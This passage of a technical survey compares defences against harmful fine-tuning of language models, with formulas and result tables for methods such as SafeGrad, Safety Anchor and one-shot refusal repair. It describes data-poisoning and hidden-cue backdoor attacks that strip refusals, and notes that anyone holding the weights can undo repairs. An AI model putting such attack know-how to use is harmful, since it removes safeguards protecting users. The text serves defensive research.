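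The table shows attack success rates on the 330-request test for Llama-2-7B-Chat and an instruction-tuned Gemma 7B. Both models had rates below 2% before fine-tuning. In the hidden-cue attack, the test requests included the cue.

| Training data | Llama 2, ordinary | Llama 2, constrained | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
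| Examples of obedience | 79.5% | 8.1% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
| Hidden-cue attack | 90.9% | 10.9% | 82.3% | 1.9% |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| School maths | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

This protection is strong for a method that uses no safety examples, only the original model's probabilities for the customer's answers. The clearest drawback was lower accuracy in maths, where Llama 2 reached 37.4%, compared with 41.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and 25.5% before any fine-tuning.

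The protection was weaker in a longer test. In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B for 20 epochs on four tasks, with a tenth of each dataset harmful. The constrained loss reduced the average share of harmful answers from 70.7% to 25.1%, as judged by a classifier trained on BeaverTails. Because a small weight isn't zero, thousands of small updates may eventually add up.

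Lu and colleagues also found that the constraint lowered accuracy by about one and a half percentage points on two classification tasks, where the entire answer may be one word that falls within the restricted tokens. But maths accuracy rose from 82.8% to 88.0%, so the constraint doesn't always make a model worse at its task.

### Distance from the safe model

Lisa, a 2024 defence from the team behind the survey of harmful fine-tuning, alternates between steps on the customer's data and steps on safety examples. To stop either phase from undoing the other, it adds a penalty for moving far from the weights where the previous phase ended, θ_prev:

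L(θ) + (ρ/2) ‖θ − θ_prev‖²

L is the loss on the current phase's data, and a larger ρ keeps the weights closer together. The penalty depends on the size of a change but not its direction, so it is the same for a harmful change as for a useful one of equal size.

Lisa protects less well as the share of harmful examples grows. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, trained Gemma 3 4B to classify film reviews and gave Lisa 100 safety examples. When 5% of the training examples were harmful, Llama Guard 3 classified 13.1% of the model's answers to harmful requests as unsafe with Lisa, compared with 34.9% without a defence. When 25% were harmful, the figures were 44.5% with Lisa and 53.8% without a defence.

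Lu and colleagues tested a distance limit more directly. They trained a model on harmful examples while keeping its weights within a distance of 1 from the original. This was a tight limit, since harmless training normally moved the weights by more than 2. Between steps 60 and 600, the distance hardly changed (0.90 to 0.88), but the share of harmful answers rose from 8% to 73%. The weights had moved to a different point about as far from the original.

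This experiment had no safety phase, so it is evidence against distance as a measure of safety more than against Lisa as a whole. Limiting distance can also prevent useful learning. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on school maths, its accuracy was 14.4% with Lisa and 41.2% without a defence.

### Gradients that conflict with safety

Yi and colleagues' own defence, SafeGrad, changes an update only if it conflicts with safety. At each step, the program computes one gradient from the customer's data, g_user, and another from safety examples, g_safe. If their dot product is negative, the program removes the part of the customer's gradient that points against safety:

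g′_user = g_user − [(g_user · g_safe) / ‖g_safe‖²] g_safe

Gradient projection removes the part of the fine-tuning gradient that lies along the safety gradient. The remainder is at right angles to the safety gradient, so a small step along it barely changes the safety loss. The program then adds the safety gradient, multiplied by a constant ρ, and takes a step in the direction opposite to the sum.

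The two gradients conflicted more as the share of harmful data rose. Their cosine similarity was 0.02 for harmless film reviews, −0.05 when a quarter of the examples were harmful and −0.16 when all of them were. The gradients were nearly perpendicular in all three cases, so a single projection removes little of the customer's gradient, but such slight conflicts can add up over a thousand steps.

SafeGrad worked well in Yi and colleagues' tests. As the proportion of poisoned fine-tuning data rose from 5% to 25%, the share of unsafe answers stayed between 3.3% and 4.4%. Accuracy on film reviews was on average 0.6 points lower than with undefended fine-tuning.

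SafeGrad also needed very few safety examples, mainly because of its loss function. It uses the KL divergence from the original model's predictions to the new model's, which compares their probabilities for every possible next token, whereas an ordinary safety loss rewards the model only for the exact words of the example answer. With ten safety examples and a poison ratio of 10%, the KL version gave 4.6% unsafe answers, compared with 31.5% for an ordinary loss. Going from 20 examples to 200 made no real difference.

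The KL version used 3.8 times the GPU resources of undefended fine-tuning, measured as memory multiplied by time, partly because it also has to run the original model. The version with an ordinary loss used about twice the resources of undefended fine-tuning, but 11.7% of its answers were unsafe in a test where the KL version's rate was 4.4%.

SafeGrad did less well against heavier poisoning. When Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, trained Qwen 3.5 4B on data that was half harmful, SafeGrad left the model clearly more harmful than before the attack. One likely reason is that g_safe is the average over a small batch, so an update can be at right angles to it and still seriously weaken the refusal of a particular request.

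### Fixed directions in weight space

SaLoRA and AsFT choose directions before training and don't recompute them at every step.

SaLoRA blocks changes that would alter how the model processes its safety examples. A layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, so an update ΔW changes the layer's output by ΔW x. SaLoRA finds the main directions of x on the safety examples, puts them in the columns of a matrix U, and removes the part of the update that acts on them:

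ΔW′ = ΔW (I − U Uᵀ)

Inputs that lie entirely within those directions then produce the same output as before. Harmful requests unlike the safety examples produce inputs that lie partly outside those directions, and training can still change how the model handles the part outside.

This may explain why SaLoRA's protection was modest when Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested it in *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing* (2025). They trained Llama 2 7B on a version of Alpaca in which a quarter of the data was harmful. The share of harmful answers was 30.9% before training, 47.4% after training without SaLoRA, and 38.1% after training with it.

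AsFT works the other way round. It takes the direction from an unaligned model's weights to the aligned model's and penalises movement in every other direction. If P projects an update Δ onto the alignment direction, the loss is

L_user(θ) + λ ‖Δ − P Δ‖²

AsFT assumes that the aligned model sits in a narrow basin of safe weights. It penalises movement at right angles to the line between the unaligned and aligned weights, because such movement would soon take the model out of the basin. This requires the weights of an unaligned version of the model but no safety examples. However, nearly all directions in a space of billions of weights are almost at right angles to any given one, so the penalty covers most of what the customer might want the model to learn.

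Kim and colleagues' results show how much such limits can reduce a model's accuracy on the task it is being trained for. They fine-tuned six models on harmless maths problems and compared several defences, including their own, which freezes a tenth of the weights after a change of axes. The table gives maths accuracy. The two Llama 3 models have low scores because they had harder problems.

| Model | Undefended | Lisa | AsFT | Freezing after a change of axes |
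|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41.2% | 14.4% | 19.7% | 39.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 45.9% | 36.2% | 28.4% | 49.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 21.5% | 8.8% | 7.8% | 22.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.1% | 11.3% | 5.7% | 13.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.8% | 65.3% | 36.6% | 70.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 67.3% | 70.9% | 71.6% | 70.8% |

AsFT cut the average success rate of direct harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak on Llama 2 7B from 20.8% to 5.3%. Freezing after a change of axes cut it to 6.9%, but with about twice the maths accuracy of AsFT. Qwen lost no accuracy with any of the three defences in the table, so a provider would have to test AsFT on its own model before ruling it out.

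Lu and colleagues object to blocking particular harmful directions because there are too many of them. They trained rank-1 LoRA adapters on harmful examples, fixing one of the two added vectors at random and training only the other. The model recovered its harmful behaviour with every random vector they tried. This is good evidence that blocking a handful of directions isn't enough. But each adapter could still adjust thousands of numbers per weight matrix, so the experiment doesn't show that any single direction can restore the behaviour by itself.

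### Probing for harmful directions

Wu and colleagues avoid fixed directions by looking for the harmful one again at every step. Their method, safety-aware probing, needs 50 harmful requests, each with both a safe and a harmful answer. It defines a contrastive safety loss as the loss on the safe answers minus the loss on the harmful ones:

L_c(W) = L(W, safe answers) − L(W, harmful answers)

A small step that increases this loss, ΔW = ε ∇L_c, makes the model slightly more harmful. The program then checks whether the same step would also lower the loss on the customer's task. If it would, for example from 1.20 to 1.15, ordinary training will tend to move the model in the harmful direction.

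To counter the drift, the program adds a small vector V, the probe, to the activations in some of the middle layers. It chooses V to increase

L_task(W + ΔW, V) − L_task(W, V)

When this difference is positive, the harmful step would increase the task loss. The program updates the weights on the customer's data with the probe in place, then computes a new probe for the next step. The finished model does not include a probe.

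Three models trained on Alpaca with probing gave harmful answers 23.1% of the time on average, compared with 37.4% for undefended fine-tuning and 32.5% for the original models. Task performance was about the same as without a defence. When a quarter of the data was harmful, Llama 2's rate with probing was 29.1%, slightly below the original model's. Averaged over three poison ratios, the rate was 23.5% with probing and Lisa together, 27.6% with probing alone and 36.5% with Lisa alone.

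These rates are still high for a safety measure, partly because the original models weren't very safe by this test. The protection also wore off when someone else retrained the finished model on harmful data. After 100 steps, the advantage over an undefended model was only about five percentage points.

Wu and colleagues' explanation of why harmless data do damage does not fit Yi and colleagues' measurements. Wu and colleagues found that the direction of training on Alpaca had a cosine similarity above 0.3 with the harmful direction in many layers, whereas Yi and colleagues found almost no conflict for film reviews. The two studies used different tasks and different definitions of harm. The contrastive loss includes harmful answers, so learning to answer requests of any kind could look like movement in the harmful direction. A model trained to classify film reviews has less to learn about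 answering requests.

### Anchoring the response to a few requests

Safety Anchor, Lu and colleagues' method from May 2026, leaves the weights free and restricts the model's internal response to a few harmful requests. Just before a model chooses a token, it has summed up the text so far in one list of numbers, the final hidden state h. The score of each candidate token t is the dot product of h with a fixed list for that token:

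score(t) = h · wₜ

However the earlier weights change, they can affect the next token only through h. Before training, the provider records the original model's final state, h₀(x), for each of K harmful requests. It then trains on the customer's data with a penalty for departing from those states:

L_user(θ) + (λ/K) Σₓ ‖h_θ(x) − h₀(x)‖²

The requests need no written answers, because the original model provides the target. With eight requests, an average of 5.7% of answers across the four tasks were harmful, compared with 70.7% for undefended fine-tuning, and average task performance was the same. One randomly chosen request reduced the rate for the film-review task from 67.8% to about 6%.

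One request is probably enough because the original model already represents harmful requests similarly to one another. The average squared distance from the anchor was about 2.5 for other harmful requests and 6.8 for harmless ones. A harmless request that resembles a harmful one may lie closer to the anchor than most harmless requests do, so a provider should check for over-refusal.

When Lu and colleagues applied the penalty at layer 30 of 32, 55.9% of answers were harmful, compared with 5.8% at the last layer. Evidently, the two layers after the penalty could still turn a protected state into a harmful answer. By the same argument, the lists wₜ must also stay fixed, as they did in these LoRA experiments, but full-parameter training could change them.

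Safety Anchor can only preserve refusals that the original model already makes. The anchored state determines only the first token of the answer, so the method may do little once a model has begun to comply. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't address jailbreaks. They drew the anchors, the harmful training data and the test requests from separate parts of one dataset, BeaverTails, and other researchers have yet to show that one anchor is enough for attacks on quite different topics.

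### Limiting how many refusals get worse

Most methods that use safety examples control the average safety loss, which can hide a few serious failures. Entesari and Fazlyab propose limiting how many safety examples get noticeably worse. For safety example i, with harmful request xᵢ and safe answer yᵢ, they measure how much the loss has risen since before fine-tuning:

Δℓᵢ = log p_original(yᵢ | xᵢ) − log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

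If 95 of 100 prompts have a rise of zero and the other five have a rise of 2.0, the average rise is only 0.1. But a rise of 2.0 means the safe answer has become about 7.4 times less probable, so the model may have stopped refusing those five requests.

Their method, chance-constrained fine-tuning, sets a threshold τ for an acceptable rise and a share α of examples that may exceed it. Training minimises the customer's loss subject to

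(number of examples with Δℓᵢ > τ) / n ≤ α

A count like this jumps suddenly as an example crosses the threshold, so it has no useful gradient. Entesari and Fazlyab replace it with a ramp that is never smaller than the count:

g(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ max[1 + β(Δℓᵢ − τ), 0] − α ≤ 0

If g is at or below zero, the share of examples over the threshold is at most α. The reverse isn't true, so the ramp constraint is stricter than the count constraint.

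The main experiments use τ = 0.1, α = 0.05 and β = 10. In the example above, exactly 5% of the prompts exceed the threshold, which a limit on the count alone would just allow. The ramp gives 0 for each of the 95 unchanged prompts and 20 for each of the other five. These values average 1.0, so g = 1.0 − 0.05 = 0.95, which clearly violates the constraint.

With these settings, the ramp equals 10 times Δℓᵢ for every example that got worse and zero for the rest. The constraint therefore still limits the average Δℓᵢ, but it counts improvements as zero, so they can't offset losses on other prompts. The limit of 0.005 is very tight. It does guarantee the intended limit on the count, because if more than 5% of the examples had risen by over 0.1, the average would exceed 0.005. But it gives no extra weight to the worst cases, whereas a curve that grew faster than a straight line would.

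#### The correction

At each step, the method looks for the permitted direction closest to the one that is best for the customer's task. Write u = −∇L_user for the desired direction. The program chooses d to minimise ‖d − u‖² subject to

∇g · d ≤ −κ g

The constant κ sets how quickly training may use up the remaining slack. The solution has a simple formula:

d = u − λ ∇g, where λ = max[(∇g · u + κ g) / ‖∇g‖², 0]

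If the desired step already satisfies the condition, λ is zero and training proceeds as usual. Otherwise the program subtracts just enough of the constraint's gradient from the step to satisfy the condition.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, a desired step of (1, 2) and a constraint gradient of (0, 1). Changing the first weight doesn't affect the constraint, but increasing the second moves the model towards violating it. If the constraint is at its limit, g = 0 and λ = 2, so the step becomes (1, 2) − 2 × (0, 1) = (1, 0), which keeps the full change to the first weight and leaves the second unchanged.

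If there is some slack, say g = −1 with κ = 1, then λ is 1 and the step is (1, 1). If the model has already exceeded the limit by the same amount (g = 1), λ is 3 and the step is (1, −1), which moves the second weight back. SafeGrad would remove the conflicting part in all three cases, even when there is slack. SPARD makes a similar correction, but does so after each step on the customer's data and controls the average loss.

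Entesari and Fazlyab set κ to one divided by the learning rate, so a single step can use up all the slack or, to a first approximation, fully correct a violation.

The guarantee requires exact values of g and its gradient. In practice, the program estimates both from ten safety examples per step. If the model has become much worse on 5% of the safety examples, about 60% of batches will contain none of them, and the program will not detect the decline. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest adding a small safety margin to the estimate.

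In tests on three models, with half the customer's data harmful, the method kept the share of harmful answers close to its level before fine-tuning. It is designed only to maintain that level. Because it measures losses relative to a reference model, it will preserve the behaviour of an unsafe one, and the Llama reference model in these tests gave harmful answers to most requests. It also measures the probability of fixed answers, so it can miss a change in what the model writes.

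### Time, data and control

The chance-constrained method roughly doubles the time per training step because it computes a second gradient. On Qwen 3.5 4B, a step took 282 milliseconds, against 137 for undefended fine-tuning. By the same measure, Lisa took about as long as undefended fine-tuning, SafeGrad 2.4 times as long and AsFT 3.7 times as long. Wu and colleagues put probing at around 2.5 times, and Lu and colleagues measured 1.07 times for Safety Anchor with eight requests. A variant of the chance-constrained method avoids the separate gradient, but in a maths test it gave 38.0% harmful answers, compared with 30.3% for the full method.

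Safety data may be a greater obstacle than time. The published test of the chance-constrained method used 5,000 pairs of prompts and safe answers, both to align the model beforehand and to measure the constraint. A provider can reuse them for every customer, but a hospital or small company fine-tuning its own model is unlikely to have that many. The test doesn't show how well the method would work with 50 pairs. A set that small would cover fewer topics, and a 5% limit on the share of examples that may get worse would mean little because it would allow only two.

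All these methods also require control over the training program. A provider lacks that control if customers write their own training code, and the developer of an open-weight model loses it on release.

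## Repairing the model after training

A provider can also let training damage a model's refusals and restore them afterwards. Repair doesn't change the training program, and in principle it doesn't depend on the learning rate or number of epochs that the customer chose. Some methods need only the weights of other versions of the model, while others need harmful examples or refusals, though in one published result a single refusal was enough.

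### Correcting the update without safety examples

Safe LoRA corrects a finished LoRA update, unlike the similarly named SaLoRA, which acts during training. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, subtract an unaligned model's weights from the aligned model's, one matrix at a time:

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

For an open-weight model such as Llama, the unaligned version is usually the base model that the developer released alongside the instruction-tuned one. The method then multiplies the customer's update ΔW by a matrix built from V:

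ΔW′ = C ΔW, where C = V Vᵀ / ‖V‖

This emphasises the part of the update that lies in the directions in which alignment changed the weights most. The program replaces ΔW with ΔW′ only in layers where their cosine similarity is low, because fine-tuning moved the weights of those layers in directions unlike those of alignment.

Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples, and counted every answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. Correcting seven layers of the fine-tuned model cut the attack success rate from 45.5% to 8.8%, compared with 3.0% before fine-tuning. The word-overlap score for summaries fell only from 50.7% to 49.8%, compared with 34% before fine-tuning.

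When the data were purely harmful, they corrected every layer, and the ASR fell from 95.8% to 3.0%. But the correction had probably removed nearly the whole update, since the corrected model had exactly the original's ASR and almost the same score on MT-Bench (6.34 and 6.31). C shrinks an update as well as filtering it. It multiplies the update by s²/‖V‖ along any direction in which alignment changed the weights by an amount s. If V had a length of 5 spread evenly over 4,096 directions, this factor would be about 0.001, and the correction would have much the same effect as deleting the customer's adapter.

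Vishnubhotla and colleagues retested Safe LoRA on harmless tasks, choosing the most accurate version of each model. They used Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers to harmful requests.

| Model and task | Accuracy, LoRA | Accuracy, Safe LoRA | Harmful, LoRA | Harmful, Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 68.5% | 67.8% | 6.9% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, science | 74.1% | 69.9% | 3.6% | 6.7% |
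| Qwen3 8B, maths | 76.8% | 81.6% | 7.0% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3 8B, science | 77.7% | 75.9% | 5.7% | 9.7% |

Safe LoRA made both models safer after maths training but less safe after science training. Choosing the safest version of Qwen instead of the most accurate one didn't help much on science. That version still gave harmful answers 6.6% of the time, and accuracy fell to 67.8%.

Weight arithmetic uses the same difference between models but adds it to the damaged weights:

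θ_repaired = θ_tuned + α (θ_aligned − θ_unaligned)

The constant α sets the strength of the correction. The idea comes from work on task vectors, in which researchers add or remove a skill by adding or subtracting the weight changes from training.

Both methods treat the difference between the two models as a safety direction, but that difference also includes everything else that turned a text predictor into an assistant. *CSULoRA* (2026), which shrinks parts of a LoRA update according to their overlap with alignment, describes the difference as only a proxy that may be noisy, incomplete or mixed up with other learning.

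### Pruning harmful weights

Antidote sets some of the damaged model's weights to zero. Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024), in *Antidote*, score each weight wⱼ by its size and by the size of the inputs Xⱼ that it receives on a calibration set of harmful examples:

score(j) = average of |wⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖

A weight of 0.02 with inputs of size 50 scores 1.0, while a weight of 0.5 with inputs of size 1 scores 0.5. The program removes the highest-scoring weights, on the theory that they contribute most to harmful answers.

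Pruning only partly repaired Llama 2 7B after it had trained on film reviews with a poison ratio of 20%, cutting the share of harmful answers from 79.4% to 64.6%. The share was 52.3% after training on film reviews alone, so pruning reversed a little over half of the increase caused by the poisoned data. Removing a quarter of the weights lowered the share to 57.0%, but accuracy on the reviews fell to 80.1%, from about 95% without pruning.

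The calibration set had 2,000 harmful examples, but its size and content made little difference. In one test, 72.1% of answers were harmful with no calibration examples, 70.6% with five and 69.3% with 1,000. Replacing the harmful examples with harmless task data raised the average rate of harmful answers by about one percentage point. The method therefore seems to remove weights that matter for answers of any kind, more than weights that are specifically harmful.

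As expected of a method that acts after training, Antidote was less sensitive to the learning rate than Lisa, which acts during training. When Huang and colleagues raised the learning rate a hundredfold on maths data, the share of harmful answers stayed between 65% and 69% with Antidote but rose from 64.4% to 77.3% with Lisa.

### Repair with a single refusal

Zhang and colleagues presented a much more effective repair at ICLR 2026. They trained damaged models for ten epochs, or ten gradient steps, on a single safety example: a general question about getting round security checks, paired with a two-sentence refusal. The training took a minute or two of computing.

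They chose the example from 256 candidates by two-level optimisation. The inner level trains the damaged model θ* on a selection of candidates, w, to produce a repaired model θ(w). The outer level looks for the selection that minimises

KL(θ₀ ‖ θ(w)) on harmful requests + KL(θ* ‖ θ(w)) on the customer's task + λ‖w‖²

The first term rewards responding to harmful requests as the original model, θ₀, would. The second rewards keeping what the model learned from the customer's training, and the last stabilises the search and favours a small selection.

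The table shows attack success rates on the 330-request test, as judged by the HarmBench classifier. In the hidden-cue attack, the test requests contained the cue.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.5% | 23.6% | 12.1% |
| After 100 harmful examples | 95.5% | 98.5% | 98.8% |
| Repaired | 0.0% | 16.4% | 10.0% |
| After 1,000 harmful examples | 99.4% | 100% | 100% |
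| Repaired | 0.0% | 17.0% | 10.6% |
| After a hidden-cue attack | 92.7% | 82.4% | 92.7% |
| Repaired | 0.0% | 18.2% | 10.6% |

Every repaired model was safer than the original, and a tenfold increase in harmful examples made almost no difference. The hidden-cue result is particularly useful because the repair example didn't contain the cue, which a provider wouldn't know. Repair also left task performance almost unchanged. After training on maths mixed with 100 harmful examples, Llama's accuracy was 84.7% both before and after repair.

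### Why one example might be enough

Zhang and colleagues argue that different safety examples push the weights in nearly the same directions, so one can stand in for many. They compared the gradient from a single example with the average gradient from the whole safety set. If the columns of U and Ū hold the main directions of the two gradients, the overlap is

φ = ‖Uᵀ Ū‖² / (the smaller number of directions)

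The overlap is 1 if one set of directions lies entirely within the other, and 0 if the two sets are at right angles. Across three general safety examples and four models, the overlap ranged from 0.75 to 0.94. The gradients were also concentrated, with the top 20 directions accounting for 86% to 95% of their squared size.

Some of this concentration is inevitable. A single example's gradient for a weight matrix can't have more independent directions than the text has tokens, so a short question and refusal will always produce a gradient with fairly few. The overlap also needs a control, such as the same measurement for a harmless question with a short answer. Without one, it's hard to tell how much of the similarity comes from safety and how much from the form of the examples.

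A direct edit of the weights gives better evidence. Zhang and colleagues took the leading k directions of the safety gradient and moved the damaged model along them without further training:

θ_repaired = θ_tuned − α η Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each uᵢ vᵢᵀ is a direction, σᵢ is its strength in the gradient and η is the learning rate. The update is weight arithmetic with a direction taken from a safety example. With α = 1 and every direction included, the update would be an ordinary gradient step. Twenty directions were enough to restore the original level of safety.

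The strength of the edit, α, had to fall within a fairly narrow range. In a test on Llama 2, the attack success rate stayed relatively high when α was small and dropped sharply once α passed 0.8. Above 1.2, the model began to refuse ordinary requests and its task performance fell rapidly.

### What the single example leaves out

The final training step uses only one example, but the published procedure also used 256 labelled candidates, a set of harmful requests, data from the customer's task and the original model. The search doesn't have to be repeated for every customer, though, because the same refusal repaired three model families and anyone can now copy it.

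For GPT-4.1, Zhang and colleagues used ten examples instead of one because OpenAI's service required at least ten. This cut the attack success rate from 96.4% to 0.0%.

The choice of example also matters. On Llama 2, whose ASR was 95.2% after harmful fine-tuning, three general refusals brought it to between 0.0% and 0.3%. Refusals on a single topic were less reliable. One about illegal activity left an ASR of 0.6%, but one about financial advice left 15.2% and one about malware left 16.4%. Even the malware refusal repaired most of the damage, but the model still fulfilled about one harmful request in six, which is too many for a provider to release it.

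A more serious gap is that Zhang and colleagues measured task performance, general knowledge and conversation but did not test for over-refusal, for example with XSTest. There is reason to check, because the repaired models refused more often than the originals, and the direct edit caused over-refusal when it was only slightly too strong. Adding more safety examples also noticeably lowered task performance. The team did not attack the repaired models again to see whether the refusals lasted.

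Guo and colleagues provide independent evidence that repair needs few examples. In Llama and Qwen models with extra safety training, ten safety examples brought the ASR back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. After fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. They don't report that fewer would have failed, so these figures don't contradict the one-example result. At the batch size and number of epochs they give for recovery, ten examples take ten gradient steps, as many as Zhang and colleagues used.

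Repair had little effect on most general abilities in these experiments, but two of the models given full-parameter training on 5,000 examples lost 10.6 and 13.0 percentage points on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about short texts. Repair also didn't restore lost knowledge. One Llama model scored 27.6% on MMLU before repair and 28.1% afterwards, barely above guessing.

### Repair without written answers

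A provider can repair a model with harmful requests alone if it still has the original. Gong, Ran and colleagues, in *Safety Misalignment Against Large Language Models* (2025), call their method self-supervised because the original model supplies the target. For each harmful request x, they compare the two models' final hidden states at the end of the request and train the damaged model to reduce the average difference:

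L(θ) = average over x of |h_θ(x) − h_original(x)|

Safety Anchor later used a similar penalty during training. Gong and colleagues used 50 requests and compared their method with ordinary training on 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe answers. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat on 50 test requests, so each request counts for two percentage points.

| Fine-tuning | Damaged | 1,000 safe answers | 50 requests, no answers |
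|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, 10 harmful examples | 90% | 64% | 0% |
| LoRA, 100 harmful examples | 86% | 66% | 26% |
| Full-parameter, 1,000 maths problems | 10% | 61% | 2% |

The 1,000 safe answers made the maths model far more harmful and cut its maths accuracy from 28.7% to 8.9%. The self-supervised repair left its accuracy at 28.2%.

This seems to conflict with one-shot repair, especially as the safe answers came from PKU-SafeRLHF. Zhang and colleagues also searched 10,000 entries from that collection, and the single example they selected brought the same Llama model to 0.0%. The quality of the answers most likely explains the difference. The selected example was a clear refusal, whereas many answers that count as safe may engage with a harmful request without saying anything dangerous. A model that learns to engage could give harmful answers to other requests. A provider should therefore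 check that its repair examples actually refuse before it collects more.

### Safety examples during or after training

Safety examples seem to work better when a provider trains the model on them after fine-tuning than when it mixes them into the customer's data. Llama 2 needed about 300 mixed-in safety examples to withstand 100 harmful ones in one earlier study, whereas training on a single refusal after fine-tuning repaired it.

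One reason is that when one safety example is mixed with 100 harmful ones, about 99% of an average training step pushes the model towards compliance, whereas during repair the whole step pushes it towards refusal.

The model can also generalise more easily from a refusal during repair, because no compliant answers contradict it. When one refusal is mixed with a hundred compliant answers, the model can learn it as an exception without changing how it treats other harmful requests.

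But timing may not account for the whole difference. Hsu and colleagues mixed ten safety examples with 100 harmful ones and got an ASR of 1.2% on Llama 2. An earlier study that mixed in 11 safety examples got 34.9% on the same model. Both studies measured ASR by counting refusal phrases, but their training settings and safety examples differed, which was evidently enough to produce the gap. When Hsu and colleagues added ten safety examples to the roughly 50,000 in Alpaca, the ASR was 80%, which fits the idea that safety examples have little influence when they make up a small share of the data. None of these studies made a fair comparison, which would use the same safety examples during and after training, with the same model and judge.

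### Judgement or a habit of refusing

Repair clearly restores the habit of refusing, but there is less evidence that it restores the model's judgement about what to refuse. Some of the training examples that worked showed poor judgement themselves. In one, the user asked to hear something bad and the assistant replied that it didn't understand the question. Training on this example reduced the attack success rate of both Llama models to 0.0%, although the reply doesn't recognise any harm or give a reason to refuse.

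The repaired models still solved maths problems and wrote database queries, so they hadn't learned to refuse everything. Guo and colleagues propose that fine-tuning mainly disturbs the link between recognising harm and refusing. If so, a crude example could restore the link, and the model would judge for itself which requests are harmful. The results for Mistral and Qwen fit this account, because repair brought them only slightly below their original rates, as if it had mostly restored their old behaviour. But maths problems look nothing like harmful requests, so even a crude rule could separate the two. Testing whether the models could still make finer distinctions would require borderline requests.

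Restored refusals also don't show that other conduct has recovered, so a provider would have to test for emergent misalignment separately.

These methods don't prevent someone from damaging the model again. Gong and colleagues put three models through three rounds of harmful fine-tuning and repair. The attacks gradually became less effective, and repair kept working on two of the models, but Mistral, which had weak safety training to begin with, was hard to repair. A hosted service can handle repeated attacks by running the repair after every fine-tuning job, which adds little expense if each repair takes only a few minutes. But anyone who has the weights can skip the repair, keep a copy from before it, or undo it with a few more steps of harmful training.

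## Hardening the model before others can train it

Filters, safety examples, restricted updates and repair all work only if whoever controls the fine-tuning wants the model to stay safe. Once a model's weights are public, the only technical defence left is one the developer built into them beforehand. A hosted fine-tuning service can also use built-in defences and combine them with others.

This has become more pressing as open-weight models have improved. Hossain and colleagues put them only several months behind the leading closed models, and the developers of those closed models have warned that they may be crossing thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Researchers say that China's embrace of open-weight models is closing its capability gap with the United States, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (October 2026).

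### What counts as success

No safeguard can stop an attacker with unlimited resources, who could simply train a new model without it. The aim is therefore to increase the training steps, data or money needed to remove the safeguard. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues assume an attacker who has only a small fraction of the resources needed for pre-training, enough for 500 steps of fine-tuning, for example. In 2023, five steps were enough to make Llama 2 comply fully with half of a set of harmful requests, so a safeguard that survived 500 would be a big improvement, even though 500 steps still take little compute.

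*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compares claims that a model resists tampering to the ratings of safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, and it doesn't cover other tools or longer attacks. A claim about a model likewise means little unless it specifies which attacks the model resists and for how long.

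### Refusals that survive a disturbance

Fine-tuning shifts a model's internal representations of text. Vaccine, a 2024 method from the team behind the survey of harmful fine-tuning, prepares the model for this by adding small disturbances to those representations during safety training, so that the model learns to give the safe answer despite them. Vaccine needs safety examples but no harmful answers, and it roughly doubles the computing needed for safety training.

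In *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) disturb the weights instead and concentrate on the safety examples that a model forgets most easily. To find these, they fine-tuned a safety-trained model on Alpaca mixed with 10% harmful data and repeatedly checked its answers to the requests in its safety examples. They called an example vulnerable if the model gave a harmful answer to its request at any check. The same examples tended to be vulnerable whatever the customer's task or the share of harmful data.

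The method then trains a fresh model on the vulnerable and the other examples as two groups. For group i, with average loss ℓᵢ on the safe answers, the objective is

fᵢ(θ) = (1 − λ) ℓᵢ(θ) + λ ℓᵢ(θ + εᵢ), where εᵢ = α ∇ℓᵢ / ‖∇ℓᵢ‖

The disturbance εᵢ is a small change to the weights, of size α, in the direction that raises the group's loss fastest. Over the course of training, λ rises from 0 to 1, so the model first learns to refuse and then learns to keep refusing when its weights shift. The full problem is

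minimise over θ the maximum over q of Σᵢ qᵢ fᵢ(θ)

Here qᵢ is the probability of drawing the next examples from group i. To raise it for the group that is doing worse, the program makes the new qᵢ proportional to qᵢ exp(η fᵢ). If both groups start at 0.5, with objectives of 2.0 and 1.0 and η = 0.5, the probabilities become 0.62 and 0.38.

Chen and colleagues used 2,000 safety examples, plus the harmful data for the trial run. They tested Llama 2 7B with full-parameter fine-tuning on four tasks, with harmful examples making up a tenth of each dataset. On average, the model gave harmful answers to 24.8% of harmful requests, which is still unsafe but lower than the 31.3% for Vaccine and 34.5% for a model with ordinary safety training. Much of the improvement came from the grouping, since without it the share for film reviews rose from 20.0% to 26.4%. The vulnerable examples found with Llama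 2 also worked for Qwen 2.5, which saved some effort.

### Making harmful examples teach less

Booster, another method from the survey team, tries to make each harmful example less useful to an attacker. During safety training, it simulates one small step of harmful fine-tuning and measures how much that step lowers the loss on harmful answers:

R(θ) = L_harm(θ) − L_harm(θ′), where θ′ = θ − ρ ∇L_harm(θ) / ‖∇L_harm(θ)‖

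Booster then minimises

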